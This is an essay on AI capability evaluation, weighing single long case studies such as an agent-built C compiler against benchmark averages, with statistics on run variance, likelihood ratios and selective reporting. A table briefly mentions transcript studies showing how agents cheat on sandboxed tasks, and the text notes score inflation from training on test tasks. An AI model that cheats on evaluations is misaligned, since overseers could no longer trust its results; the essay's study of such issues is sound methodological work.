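# When case studies should outweigh benchmark scores in judging what AI systems can do

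## Benchmarks, case studies and the argument for trusting one case

Researchers mostly use benchmarks to find out what an AI system can do. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, scored by a fixed rule, with the results averaged. A case study examines one or a few attempts at a task in detail, including how the result came about. The two can give very different impressions of the same system, and people who study AI disagree about how much weight a single case deserves.

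Claude Opus 4.6, a language model that Anthropic released in February 2026, has many benchmark scores and case studies. Epoch AI, which tracks benchmark results, lists it at 79% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real faults in public software projects, and at 27% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems. The month the model was released, Carlini, an Anthropic researcher, put 16 copies of it to work on a C compiler, a program that translates code written by people into instructions a processor can run. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, he reports that the copies produced 100,000 lines of code over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, for just under $20,000. The compiler could build a bootable version of Linux for three families of processor, and could also compile and run the game Doom.

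The 79% score shows roughly how often Opus 4.6 fixes the kind of fault in the set, and readers can compare it with other models' scores on the same test. It gives little indication of whether the model could complete a two-week project. The compiler shows that Opus 4.6, set up in Carlini's way, completed one such project at least once, but not how often it would do so again.

"Set up in Carlini's way" refers to both the software around Opus 4.6 and the work Carlini did to get the most out of it. Opus 4.6 is a model, a trained network that takes in text and puts out text. An agent is a model that acts through tools, for example by running commands and editing files. The scaffold (Carlini's word is "harness") is the software that gives an agent its tools, memory and instructions. Carlini's scaffold restarted Claude whenever it finished a job, and each agent claimed its next job by writing a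 small lock file so that no two would take the same one. The transcript, or log, is the record of what an agent wrote and did during a run. Elicitation is the effort people put into prompts, tools, budget and retries to get the best a model can do, and Carlini did a lot of it. When all 16 agents got stuck on the same bug in Linux, he wrote a test that compiled most of the files with GCC, an established compiler, and the rest with Claude's, so that each agent could look for faults in different files. Nobody gives that much attention to every task in a benchmark of several hundred.

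### Why researchers turned to long single tasks

Benchmarks become less useful over time. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel, Solaiman and colleagues, 2026) examined 60 language-model benchmarks and found nearly half of them saturated, which makes it hard to tell models apart by their scores. Older benchmarks were more often saturated and expert-curated ones less often, while making the test data public or keeping it private made no difference. Scores can also rise quickly. Epoch AI now lists a top score of 100% on FrontierMath Tier 4, where Opus 4.6 scored 27%.

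Saturation is a weaker reason to abandon averages than it sounds, though, because people keep building harder tests. Google DeepMind and the firm Artificial Analysis made one from 200 professional jobs that would each take an experienced specialist three to eight hours, such as checking a building's floor plans against its elevations. The leading model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 56.6%, according to Spider's Web's *Piszą wiersze, a nie radzą sobie z planem budynku* (2026). That score is the average weighted share of the harder requirements that the model met, and doesn't measure how many jobs it finished without a mistake.

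The better reasons for trusting one case concern what an average can measure. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, argue that benchmark scores can overstate or understate ability. A task specified precisely enough to grade automatically is also precise enough for a developer to train on, which can inflate scores. Scores can also be too low, because an agent that could do the job may fail on a CAPTCHA or a rate limit. Repeating the compiler project a hundred times would cost about two million dollars, but Kapoor and colleagues argue that only an estimate of average performance needs so many repetitions. Someone who wants to know the best a system can do may learn more from one attempt with a generous budget. Carlini likewise wanted to see what models can "just barely achieve today" so that he could prepare for what they will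 later do reliably.

Reiter also argues, in *Comparing performance of LLMs is not very interesting*, that qualitative findings about what the technology can and cannot do stay useful for longer than tables of scores, because newer models have replaced the ones tested by the time a paper reaches its readers. His example is a study of health advice in which all the models did much better when they received the medical scenario directly than when members of the public described it to them. The study was a randomised experiment with many participants, so it supports examining how systems succeed and fail more than it supports using small samples.

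Even so, AI systems are being given single long tasks more often. Kapoor and colleagues describe ten from between February 2025 and March 2026, including a Claude model that played Pokémon and spent about 80 hours stuck in one part of the game, and an agent that ran a small shop in Anthropic's office. Costs ranged from under $100 to tens of thousands of dollars. Budgets have since grown. Sumner's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) describes moving Bun, a widely used JavaScript tool, from Zig to Rust, largely with an unreleased version of Claude Fable 5. The Decoder's *Bun ditches Zig for Rust with help from Claude Fable 5* reports that the work used about 64 Claude instances, took 11 days, involved over a million lines of code and cost roughly $165,000.

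### From question-and-answer tests to open-world evaluations

Kapoor and colleagues arrange evaluations on a five-level scale, from cheap automatic tests to studies that take a lot of expert labour. These studies become necessary once models are too capable for the simpler tests.

| Level | Examples | What evaluators get from it |
|---|---|---|
| Question-and-answer benchmarks | MMLU, GPQA | A quick check of broad knowledge, often in a multiple-choice format that real users seldom need |
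| Open-ended chat benchmarks | WildBench, Arena-hard-auto | More nuance, but only over a single reply or a short exchange |
| Outcome-only agent benchmarks | SWE-bench, WebArena | Whether an agent completed a realistic task, without how |
| Agent benchmarks with log analysis | METR's Time Horizon, transcript studies by the UK AI Security Institute | How agents succeed, fail or cheat, on predefined tasks in a sandbox (a sealed-off test environment) |
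| Open-world evaluations | The C compiler, the office shop | The most an agent can do on a long task, at the price of reproducibility |

The name of a low-level test can suggest a broader ability than its tasks measure. The talk *How do we know what AI can (and can't) do?* points out that a score of 87% for "graduate-level reasoning" on GPQA is based on 448 multiple-choice questions in three subjects. The levels also overlap. OpenAI designed GDPval, a set of long professional tasks, for human experts to grade, which puts it close to the top of the scale, but in the commonly reported version a language model grades the tasks, which makes it more like an outcome-only benchmark.

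An open-world evaluation, then, is a case study of an AI agent on a long, messy task, usually in a real setting, that people judge mainly by qualitative analysis. In the essay version of their paper Kapoor and colleagues offer five loose criteria for it:

1. The agent works in a real deployment setting and not in a sandbox.
2. The task would take a person days or weeks.
3. There is one task, or a small set.
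4. People may step in when the agent hits a hurdle, so as to bring out the most it can do.
5. The evaluation consists mainly of in-depth study of the logs, with no single average driving the result.

None of the five criteria is decisive alone; the overall pattern matters. The compiler fails the openness criterion outright, since its agents worked in containers without internet access. Kapoor and colleagues count it anyway, because it was a single long task with human intervention and qualitative analysis. It only roughly fits the intervention criterion too, since Carlini describes his agents as working "without active human intervention" and kept changing the tests around them instead. He also calls the project a "capability benchmark", because he has given the same assignment to successive Claude 4 models. (Opus 4.5 produced a compiler that passed large test suites but could not compile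 any large real project.) The project is still a case study, because it has one task and no average.

### The argument in three premises

Someone who takes the compiler as proof that Opus 4.6 can write a compiler is relying on an argument that people rarely spell out. It goes like this:

1. The claim is that a system can do X under stated conditions.
2. A system without the capability would almost never produce this result by chance.
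3. Inspection excludes the rival explanations, that is, non-random accounts of the success that do not credit the system with the capability, such as copying or human help.

Therefore the case establishes the claim, and a low average on other tasks does not refute it.

In the first premise, "can" means "does at least sometimes" under the conditions of the case: 16 agents, two weeks, about $20,000, very good tests, and GCC available as a reference. X also has to be stated precisely, because the compiler has limits. On ordinary PC processors it still uses GCC for one early stage of starting Linux, because its own code for that stage is over 60 kilobytes and the limit is 32. The programs it produces run less efficiently than those GCC produces with all optimisations switched off. The case might therefore establish that Opus 4.6 can write a C compiler that builds Linux, with some help from GCC.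 Carlini doesn't claim that Opus 4.6 can write a replacement for GCC, and that claim would be false.

A guesser gets a four-option question right one time in four, so one correct answer is weak evidence of ability. Guessing does not produce 100,000 lines of code that start an operating system. Carlini may still have been lucky in another way, if Opus 4.6 would finish such a project only one time in fifty and he happened to see the success. But a system that succeeds one time in fifty *can* do the task, in the first premise's sense of the word, so this kind of luck does not weaken the argument. It would matter to someone who planned to rely on the system.

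Trusting a single case depends mostly on inspecting it. Carlini's agents had no internet access, so they could not look up an existing compiler, but it is unclear how much the model had absorbed from compiler source code during training. Carlini also published the code, and outsiders read it. Willison (2026) reports in *The Claude C Compiler* that Chris Lattner, who created the compiler projects LLVM and Clang, reviewed the code and was generally impressed. A review of the finished code is good evidence of what the agents made, but weaker evidence of how they made it.

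The last clause of the conclusion, about low averages, seems obvious when the benchmark has little to do with the case. Epoch AI reports that Opus 4.6 solved 21% of a set of chess puzzles, and nobody would cite that as a reason to doubt the compiler. A low average on closely related tasks would matter more. If Opus 4.6 had failed nearly every small programming exercise, copying or hidden help would become much more likely explanations for a working compiler. Such an average still would not refute the claim, but it would be a good reason to inspect the evidence more closely.

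The argument for trusting one case also supports only the conclusion that a system has a capability, not that it lacks one. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi observe in *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* that current evaluations readily show that a model can do something but rarely give rigorous evidence that it cannot.

### "A sample of one is not science"

Kapoor and colleagues expect readers to dismiss open-world evaluations as unscientific because each typically has a sample size of one, there is no standard procedure, and nobody else can cleanly reproduce the run. They concede all of this but still think the evaluations are worthwhile. The complaint combines several objections, however, which affect different parts of the argument.

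One objection is that the result was a fluke, which disputes the premise about chance. In an example from GDELT Project's *AGI & LLM Reasoning*, a model looking at an image connected the Russian words for "great game" with geopolitical strategy, unprompted, and a researcher hailed this as a glimmer of general intelligence. On another try, the model took the same words for the name of an organisation's website. GDELT Project wants three to five runs before anyone announces such a result, which seems right for a remark of a sentence or two, because models produce enormous numbers of remarks and people pass on the striking ones. Bigger achievements can be selected in the same way. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, a study of two research projects, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out that a developer could submit many AI-written papers to conferences and report only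 the acceptances. The compiler is much less open to this objection, because an incapable system would not produce one by chance in any plausible number of unreported attempts.

Repetition matters far more to someone who wants to depend on an agent. ShellBench, a benchmark of everyday chores, ran every task three times under identical conditions. Even the top scorer, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded all three times on fewer than half of the tasks, according to UA.News' *AI agents failed more than a third of everyday task attempts*. A single success on one of those chores would be poor evidence that the next attempt would succeed.

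Other critics suspect that the system got the right answer for the wrong reason. Mitchell, in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, lists two ways this happens. In approximate retrieval, a model pieces an answer together from similar questions and answers in its training data. In shortcut learning, it exploits some accidental pattern in the test. This objection challenges the premise about inspection and has little to do with sample size, because a model that answers a thousand questions by a shortcut has shown only that it can use the shortcut. Mitchell is writing about benchmarks, and complains that studies of them almost always report accuracy alone. Case studies are also weak here, because readers often have to take the experimenters' word for what happened. Carlini works for the company whose model he tested, as does Sumner, who discloses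 this at the top of his post.

The objection that one case doesn't generalise succeeds against anyone who has broadened the claim in the first premise. Kapoor and colleagues trace the dispute over the compiler to this kind of broadening. Enthusiasts saw months of expert engineering done in days. Critics saw how far the product fell short of what a competent compiler engineer would deliver, and one complaint on its public issue page was that it failed on "hello world", the traditional first exercise for beginners. Both camps could be right, since they had different capabilities in mind.

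Kapoor and colleagues also concede that open-world evaluations cannot rank models, because two runs of one agent may differ more than two agents do. A buyer choosing between two models should therefore look at averages. This limitation doesn't weaken any of the three premises, because none of them compares one system with another.

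## Capability claims and the evidence each one needs

The argument for trusting a single case applies to claims that a system can do X under stated conditions. People who cite the C compiler are often making a different claim. A manager who reads about it might conclude that Opus 4.6 usually finishes such projects, that it would beat a rival model at them, or that her own programmers would work faster with it. The compiler is some evidence for all of these conclusions but doesn't settle any of them.

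The table separates five kinds of claim and gives the least evidence that would settle each one.

| Claim | Example | Least evidence that settles it |
|---|---|---|
| Existence: the system can do X at least sometimes | Opus 4.6, in Carlini's setup, can write a C compiler that builds Linux | One success, after an inspection close enough to exclude chance and rival explanations |
| Rate: it does X with frequency p | It finishes such projects 60% of the time | Repeated attempts at a fair sample of such projects, counting every attempt |
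| Comparative: it does X better than another system | It writes better compilers than some rival model | Both systems on the same tasks under the same conditions, with enough runs that the gap clearly exceeds the variation between runs |
| Absence: it cannot do X | It cannot write a replacement for GCC | Failures despite strong elicitation, and a good reason to think that more effort would not help |
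| Causal effect: using it improves people's results | Programmers build compilers faster with it | A comparison between people who have the system and similar people who don't, normally through random assignment |

A success rate above zero implies the existence claim. Otherwise, the five claims are largely independent. For example, a model can beat every rival at a task and still fail at it nearly every time.

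### Does one success prove an ability?

So far "can" has meant "does at least sometimes", and many philosophers would say that this makes abilities too easy to have. In *Will, Freedom and Power* (1975), Anthony Kenny describes a hopeless darts player who hits the bull's-eye once in his life and cannot repeat it. Hitting it was possible for him, since he did it, but Kenny denies that he has the ability to do so. Kenny is arguing against the theory that a person is able to do something if, given her makeup and circumstances, she does it in some possible situation. That theory implies that people are able to do anything they have ever done by accident.

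In his 1956 lecture "Ifs and Cans" (in *Philosophical Papers*, 1961), J. L. Austin describes a golfer who tries to hole a very short putt, misses, and kicks himself because he could have holed it. The golfer means that he could have holed it in exactly those conditions, not that he would have on a smoother green. Austin thinks this makes sense, because people with an ability sometimes fail for no particular reason. A single success or failure therefore doesn't settle whether someone has an ability. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) applies this to language models, treating a capability as a regularity in behaviour that one result cannot establish. It warns that a model may fail a single item because the wording is ambiguous or the model's answer is misread.

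Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, adapt the philosophical debate to AI. They propose that a model has a capability to do X just when it would reliably succeed at X if it "tried". To show why they require reliability, they imagine a program called UNIFORM, which ignores its input and picks each next word fragment at random from its vocabulary. UNIFORM has some chance of producing any text, including a working compiler, so if a merely possible success were enough, it would be able to do almost everything a language model can. Harding and Sharadin grant that in one sense a model must be capable of what it has just done, but they think evaluators are rarely interested in that sense.

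A model "tries" to do X, in this sense, when the best explanation of its output is that the output is directed at X. The model need not want anything. We can test this by changing the input. Suppose a user tells a model to answer 57 whatever the question, and then asks for the sum of 23 and 34. The answer is correct, but the model wasn't adding. If the user changes 23 to 24, the model will still answer 57. A model that is adding should change its answer when the numbers change and keep it when only the phrasing does.

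Their full procedure queries the model many times under several sets of background conditions, such as different prompts or sampling settings. Evaluators throw away the outputs that were not directed at X. If the model reliably succeeds on the rest under at least one set of conditions, it has the capability. Austin's golfer passes this test easily, because reliable success allows for a miss, and Kenny's darts player fails it.

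A single case may still show an ability. I don't think the darts player is a good model for the compiler, and a distinction in Kikkert's *Ability's Two Dimensions of Robustness* helps explain why.

Kikkert distinguishes between having control on a particular occasion and being able to succeed across a variety of circumstances. Control on the occasion is the difference between using an ability and getting lucky. A dart throw is over in a second, so it leaves little evidence of control. The agents building the compiler repeatedly ran into failing tests and repaired the code. A long project contains many small successes that depend on one another, so the record of even one such project can show control, though not that the agents would manage a different project.

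### A system that succeeds once in fifty tries

The accounts differ on whether a system that rarely succeeds at a task can do it. If a model, under fixed settings, solves a certain programming task in 2% of its attempts, then it can do the task under the weak reading of "can". Kenny would presumably disagree if the model's successes looked like the darts player's. Austin's example gives little guidance because it concerns a very short putt, which the golfer would normally hole.

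*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026), a paper on how training changes a model's reasoning, uses two thresholds for a model's probability of success on a task. The model is capable of the task if that probability reaches δ, a minimum set to exclude "lucky guesses". Below ε, a much smaller bound, success is effectively impossible. Unless δ is very low, a task that a model completes 2% of the time falls between the two. The paper describes such tasks as the frontier of the model's learning and leaves them out of most of its analysis.

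No single value of the threshold δ would suit every task. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) lists hitting a Major League fastball among the rare and notable abilities, though even the best batters miss many of these pitches. Harding and Sharadin also let the threshold vary. They note that for a harmful capability, such as producing hate speech, people may be concerned if the model does it in even one situation.

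Harding and Sharadin's own verdict on the 2% model depends on what happened in the other 49 attempts. If the model refused 49 times and succeeded the one time it tried, no failures count against it, although one try is very weak evidence. If all 50 were real attempts, the model is unreliable under those settings but might be reliable under others. A scaffold could have the model make 200 attempts, run tests on each program and submit one that passes. If the attempts were independent and the tests perfect, it would submit a correct program about 98% of the time. They count sampling procedures as background conditions, so the model might then qualify as able. They also think that sufficiently complex scaffolding creates a new model, in which case the ability belongs to the model and scaffold together.

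The first premise still holds, as long as "can" is not read too strongly. A report that a system did X once, with the number of attempts and the conditions, gives both sides the information they need. They can then agree on what the system did even if they disagree about whether to call it "able" to do X.

### One good run out of fifteen

Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) provide a real example of rare success in *ResearchGym*. They took five machine-learning papers that conferences had singled out in 2025 and removed each paper's new method from its code. An agent running on GPT-5 then had to invent its own method and beat the older methods, or baselines, that remained. It made three runs at each paper, each limited to 12 hours and $10 of model use. Only one of the 15 runs beat the baseline on the main task, and on average the agent completed 26.5% of the sub-tasks.

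That one run also beat the published solution, which the agent had not seen, by about 7% when the comparisons on two measures are averaged. The task was to explain a model's predictions on time-series data. On one measure, the agent scored 0.589 against the published method's 0.463, a gap far larger than the variation of 0.007 that the original paper reported. On the other, it scored 0.525, worse than both the published method's 0.602 and the baseline's 0.573. Anyone who cites this run as proof that GPT-5 can outdo published research should say which measure they mean.

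The existence claim still looks fairly well supported. Garikaparthi and colleagues examined the run and found that the agent kept track of its results, made targeted changes and recovered from errors, showing a control that the darts player lacks. They also found that its method was new and complemented the published one.

The rate is much less certain. One success in 15 is 6.7%, but a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.2% to 32%, and even that range assumes that the five papers were equally hard. The time-series paper alone had one success in three, which gives an interval from under 1% to about 91%. GPT-5 was released in August 2025, so its success rate is weak evidence about newer models. However, Garikaparthi and colleagues saw a similar gap between best and typical results with agents running on Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2-Codex.

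### What repeated attempts can buy

People who have a system that rarely succeeds can run it again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p, and k independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The probability of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 5% and k = 20, this is 64%. Reaching 95% takes 59 attempts when p is 5% and 149 when p is 2%.

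The 64% is useful only if someone can tell which output succeeded. A person who picks one of the 20 outputs at random has only a 5% chance of getting a good one. ResearchGym's agent could call a grading script to score its work, and Carlini's agents had tests, but many tasks have no such check. An imperfect check may not be enough either. Suppose a checker passes every correct answer and 10% of the wrong ones. Out of 100 attempts at p = 5%, it would pass about 5 correct answers and 9 or 10 wrong ones, so roughly two thirds of the answers it passes would be wrong.

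The formula also assumes that attempts are independent, which ResearchGym gives reason to doubt. Garikaparthi and colleagues looked at more than 20 runs on one of the papers, about teaching a model new categories without making it forget old ones. Every run used a variation of the same approach under a different name. If that approach cannot beat the baseline, more runs of it won't help. Giving the best run on each paper another 12 hours and $10 also didn't improve the results.

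A model that scores 5% on a benchmark might have a 5% chance of solving each task, or it might always solve one task in twenty and never solve the others. Making 20 attempts at each task would raise the share it solves at least once to about 64% in the first case, but leave it at 5% in the second. Most models are probably somewhere in between, so treating a benchmark average as the chance of success on every task will usually overstate what repetition can achieve.

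Someone who depends on a system needs a different calculation, because every attempt has to work. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the probability that all k attempts succeed is p^k. A system that succeeds 90% of the time has only a 12% chance of completing 20 jobs without a failure.

### Rates and comparisons

How capable a model appears can depend heavily on the success rate required. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI agents, measures how long a task a model can handle, based on the time skilled people need for the same task. It fits a curve to the model's successes and failures to estimate the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, which it calls the 50% time horizon. For Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that METR added to its chart in May 2026, the 50% horizon was at least 16 hours, though METR considers measurements above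 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. The 80% horizon was about 3 hours. Anyone who can tolerate only one failure in five should therefore use the three-hour figure, and most employers would consider even that failure rate high.

Rate claims also depend on how evaluators sample the tasks. Jo and Wilson (2025), in *What Does Your Benchmark Really Measure?*, argue that a benchmark score is already an inference about capability, because it relies on one phrasing of each question to represent all the ways people might ask it. They tested seven small open models on eight tasks, using both the original questions and reworded versions. In 38 of the 56 model-task pairs, accuracy on the original wording was systematically different from accuracy on the reworded versions, by up to 15 percentage points. Adding more questions in the same style would not remove this error.

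The error is a particular problem for comparative claims because its direction varied from model to model. The same wording could raise one model's score and lower another's, and Jo and Wilson show that this can distort a ranking. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (Burden, 2024) adds that even a sound ranking may reveal little about capability. A system that scores 80% is probably better than one that scores 50%, but if the test was trivially easy, both may be poor.

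Single runs are an even worse basis for comparing systems. On the ResearchGym paper about learning new categories, the GPT-5 agent's best accuracy was 80.4%, but its average over three runs was 30.8%. A rival that scored 60% in its only run would look much better than GPT-5's average and much worse than its best. In Carlini's compiler project, Opus 4.6 succeeded where Opus 4.5 had failed. The contrast is striking, but treating it as settled assumes that Opus 4.5 would also have failed on further attempts, which is an absence claim and needs its own evidence.

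### Whether people do better with the system

Harding and Sharadin distinguish what a model can do from what a user can do with it. A model that cannot create malware might still enable inexperienced programmers to create it. A model can also be capable of a task that users fail at even with its help, as in the health-advice experiment that Reiter cites. Evidence about the model alone therefore cannot establish how access to it affects what users can do. This also applies to dangerous uses, where evaluators use "uplift" to mean how much access to a system raises people's success at a task.

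METR's *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) shows how badly people can misjudge AI's effect on their own productivity. Sixteen experienced developers worked on 246 tasks in software projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI tools. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. They actually took 19% longer on the tasks where they could use AI.

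These were skilled people judging their own work shortly after doing it, as case study writers usually do. Carlini and Sumner are well placed to report what their agents built and what it cost, but they could not observe how long the same work would have taken without AI. For a project as big and quick as Bun's, it would be strange to insist on a trial before believing that AI saved time. A developer's feeling that AI makes ordinary work 20% faster deserves much less trust.

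The 19% slowdown no longer describes current tools. In February 2026, METR's *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* reported a later experiment in which developers returning from the original trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. For newly recruited developers the estimate was 4% less, and that interval also included zero. METR thought the true speedup was probably larger, because many developers had become unwilling to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of developers said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI, and these may well have been the tasks where it would have helped most. A randomised trial needs people who will accept either assignment, and they become harder to find as the tools improve.

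## When chance is a live explanation

The argument for trusting a single case assumes that a system without the capability would almost never produce the result by chance. Almost everyone would grant this for the C compiler. It is much less safe to assume for a good score on a short multiple-choice test, where someone has to calculate the odds of getting that score by guessing.

The standard tool is a significance test. A researcher assumes that chance alone produced the result, for example that the model guessed every answer, and computes how often chance would give a result at least as good as the observed one. This probability is the p-value, and researchers usually reject the chance explanation when it falls below 5%. The test addresses only chance, so a model that had copied its answers would pass as easily as one that had worked them out. ICLR Blogposts' *Towards more rigorous evaluations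 of language models* recommends p-values only as a coarse filter, and quotes the statistician Yoav Benjamini, who calls them "a first line of defence against being fooled by randomness".

### Four places where chance enters

Chance can affect results through guessing, variation between runs, the choice of tasks, and the choice of which runs to report. How much guessing matters depends on the form of the answer. A guesser has a one-in-four chance of getting a four-option question right, but gets ten in a row right only about once in a million tries.

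Runs vary because a language model normally picks each word fragment partly at random. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on business software, one agent scored anywhere from 0.000 to 0.679 on the same task over three runs, although the testers had reset the software to the same state before each run. Identical averages can hide such differences. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* describes two runs of GPT-5 Pro on 48 hard mathematics problems. The model solved six problems each time, but only four were the same. (The second run used a different setup, which may explain part of the difference.)

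Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured how much scores on SWE-bench Verified vary between repeated runs. They tested 12 combinations of model, scaffold and temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words. They ran each combination ten times on all 500 tasks, for 60,000 attempts in total. The best and worst runs of the same combination differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points.

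Runs still differed at temperature zero, which should in theory make them identical. Small rounding differences in the computation made them diverge, often within the first few percent of the text, and the agents ended up with different solutions. For one model, DeepSWE-preview, zero temperature also lowered the average score from 31.4% to 20.4% in one scaffold, so using it to get a steadier measurement would have meant measuring a worse agent.

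The same data include an average that overstates what repeated attempts can achieve. In the other scaffold, DeepSWE-preview solved an average of 34.4% of tasks per attempt. If every task had a 34.4% chance of being solved, the model would solve 88% of them at least once in five tries and fewer than 1% all five times. The actual figures were 52.9% and 15.5%, because the model solved some tasks reliably and others rarely or never.

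The choice of tasks would matter even if a model always gave the same answers. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a benchmark as a random sample from a much larger imaginary pool. A different sample would have given a different score. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls this "data noise" and the variation between runs "prediction noise". Together, they give DeepSWE-preview's score of 34.4% on 500 tasks a standard error (the typical distance between a measured score and the true one) of about 2.1 points. The variation between runs alone was 1.5 points, which accounts for about half of the total variance (1.5² is about half of 2.1²).

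Finally, people choose which runs to show, and they are more likely to show a striking one.

Only some of these sources of chance can undermine an existence claim. Guessing can, because a system can guess correctly without having the capability. Variation between runs can't, because an unusually good run still happened. The choice of tasks matters only when generalising to other tasks. Wang similarly argues that data noise is irrelevant when the aim is to solve a specific open problem, such as P versus NP. Selective reporting is a danger when each attempt could succeed by fluke, because every unreported attempt was another chance for a fluke.

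### How much a result should change someone's mind

A p-value describes how well chance explains a result, but not how well the capability would explain it. The likelihood ratio compares the two:

likelihood ratio = probability of the result if the claim is true ÷ probability of the result if the claim is false

The odds someone should give the claim afterwards are the odds they gave it beforehand multiplied by this ratio. If the ratio is 10, even odds become ten to one in favour.

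Suppose a model gets nine out of 20 four-option questions right. A guesser would average five, and would get nine or more about 4% of the time. A significance test is useful here because you can't see this from the score alone. The result just passes the usual 5% threshold, but it is only modest evidence that the model knows something. A guesser scores exactly nine 2.7% of the time, compared with 17.7% for a model whose true success rate is 45%, the rate that best fits the result. The likelihood ratio is therefore at most about 6.5. Someone who had given the model a one-in-ten chance of knowing anything about the subject should now raise that to at most about 42%.

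The ratio also depends on the claim. A model with a true success rate of 80% would score exactly nine only about 0.05% of the time, so this score is nearly 60 times more likely from a guesser than from such a model. A statistically significant result can therefore be strong evidence against the claim it is used to support.

Chance is not a plausible explanation for a working program of several thousand lines. If the program contains 1,000 places where a wrong choice would break it, and a guesser has an even chance at each, the guesser will get them all right about once in 10^301 tries. A significance test would add nothing to the existence claim, because nobody seriously believes the model was typing at random. The remaining doubts concern explanations other than chance.

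Those rivals put a ceiling on the likelihood ratio. Let r be the probability that some rival, such as copying, would produce the result even though the system lacks the capability. The probability of the result if the claim is false is then at least r. The probability if the claim is true is at most 1. So

likelihood ratio ≤ 1/r

If r is 5%, the ratio cannot exceed 20, even if the chance of a lucky guess is one in 10^301. Someone who had given the claim a 1% chance should end up at no more than about 17%. A program twice as long would make guessing even less likely, but it would raise the limit only if it were also harder to copy. Inspection that brought r down to 0.1% would raise the limit to 1,000. In practice r is a judgement, not a measured frequency, so the formula is mainly useful for showing where more work would help.

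ICLR Blogposts gives an example in which a statistical test could not rule out chance as the explanation. In 2024 Mirzadeh and colleagues took 100 school mathematics questions from a well-known benchmark and wrote 50 new versions of the set with different numbers. They thought it noteworthy that models' scores varied between versions. According to ICLR Blogposts, if a model has a 74% chance of answering each question correctly, its score on 100 questions will typically vary by about 4.4 points, which is enough to explain one model's range of roughly 69% to 81%.

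Most models also did worse on the new versions than on the originals. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that the models might have seen the originals in training, but the example they published also used larger numbers than the original question. For that question, an ICLR blog post estimated that one small model would get all the arithmetic right 82.1% of the time with the new numbers and 86.6% with numbers closer to the original. That 4.5-point difference is close to the model's actual drop of 5.9 points. Even a very small p-value would not show whether the drop came from the larger numbers or from having seen the originals in training.

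### 72% against 70%

Comparisons between models are where chance causes the most trouble. Suppose model A scores 72% on a 500-question benchmark and model B scores 70%. The standard error of a score p on n questions is

√(p(1 − p)/n)

This comes to about 2.0 points for each model. Squaring the two errors, adding them and taking the square root gives a standard error of about 2.9 points for the difference. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from B being 3.6 points better to A being 7.6 points better. Chance alone could easily produce the two-point gap.

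This calculation assumes that the two models answered different sets of questions. If they answered the same 500, only the questions that one model got right and the other got wrong help show which is better. A's two-point lead is ten questions. If the models differed on 100 questions and A got 55 of them right, a fair coin would produce a split at least that uneven about 37% of the time. If they differed on only 20 and A got 15 right, it would do so about 4% of the time. The same two-point lead is good evidence that A is better only in the second case.

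Miller's formula for paired questions subtracts the part of the error that the two models share:

standard error of the difference = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 × c × SE_A × SE_B)

Here c is the correlation between the models' scores on individual questions. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024) reports correlations between 0.3 and 0.7 for frontier models on popular benchmarks. In the example, that would reduce the error from 2.9 points to between 2.4 and 1.6. Wang's rule of thumb, based on more than 100,000 pairs of models, is that the paired error about equals the error on one model's score, here 2.0 points. Even with an error of 1.6 points, a two-point lead is not statistically significant. With a correlation of 0.5, Miller's sample-size formula gives about 4,000 questions for an 80% chance of detecting a true two-point gap, compared with about 8,000 without pairing.

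Running each model several times on every question and averaging the results also helps, because much of the noise that remains after pairing comes from variation between runs. Wang calculates that on HumanEval, a coding test with 164 questions, a gap between two models' scores has to reach about 11 points to be significant without pairing, 8 with pairing, and 2 to 4 with both pairing and averaging.

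Error bars can also be too narrow. The 2,500 questions in the MGSM benchmark are 250 problems translated into several languages, and a model that fails a problem in French will probably fail it in German. When Miller accounted for this overlap, the standard error nearly doubled. Ordinary error bars also omit the systematic effect of how benchmark writers word questions, which Jo and Wilson found in GPT-4.1 as well as in small open models.

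Researchers disagree somewhat about what a single run of each system can establish. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes one setup that led another by 0.054 on a family of tasks after a single run, with one task contributing an advantage of 0.300. It argues that a small p-value doesn't make such a comparison reliable, because the test covers only those two runs, not the methods behind them. Wang is less pessimistic because, if luck on one question is independent of luck on the next, the spread of results across hundreds of questions already includes the variation between runs. The stricter view seems right when there are few tasks, or when something affects a whole run at once, such as an overloaded server. Either way, Bjarnason and colleagues are right to be suspicious of announced improvements of two or three points from single runs on 500 tasks.

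### Successes without a denominator

Suppose an agent succeeds at a task 1% of the time, and its developer tries 200 times and publishes only the successes. The chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99^200, or about 87%. Readers who see only an impressive run may think the agent is reliable.

The harm from selective reporting depends on whether the 1% of successes are real. If they are, the agent can do the task in the weak sense of "can", and readers have been misled only about the rate. If they are flukes, such as wrong answers that a faulty checker accepts, selective reporting destroys most of the evidence. When a single attempt has a 1% chance of a fluke, a success can have a likelihood ratio of up to 100. With 200 hidden attempts, an incapable system would produce at least one apparent success 87% of the time, so the ratio cannot exceed about 1.15.

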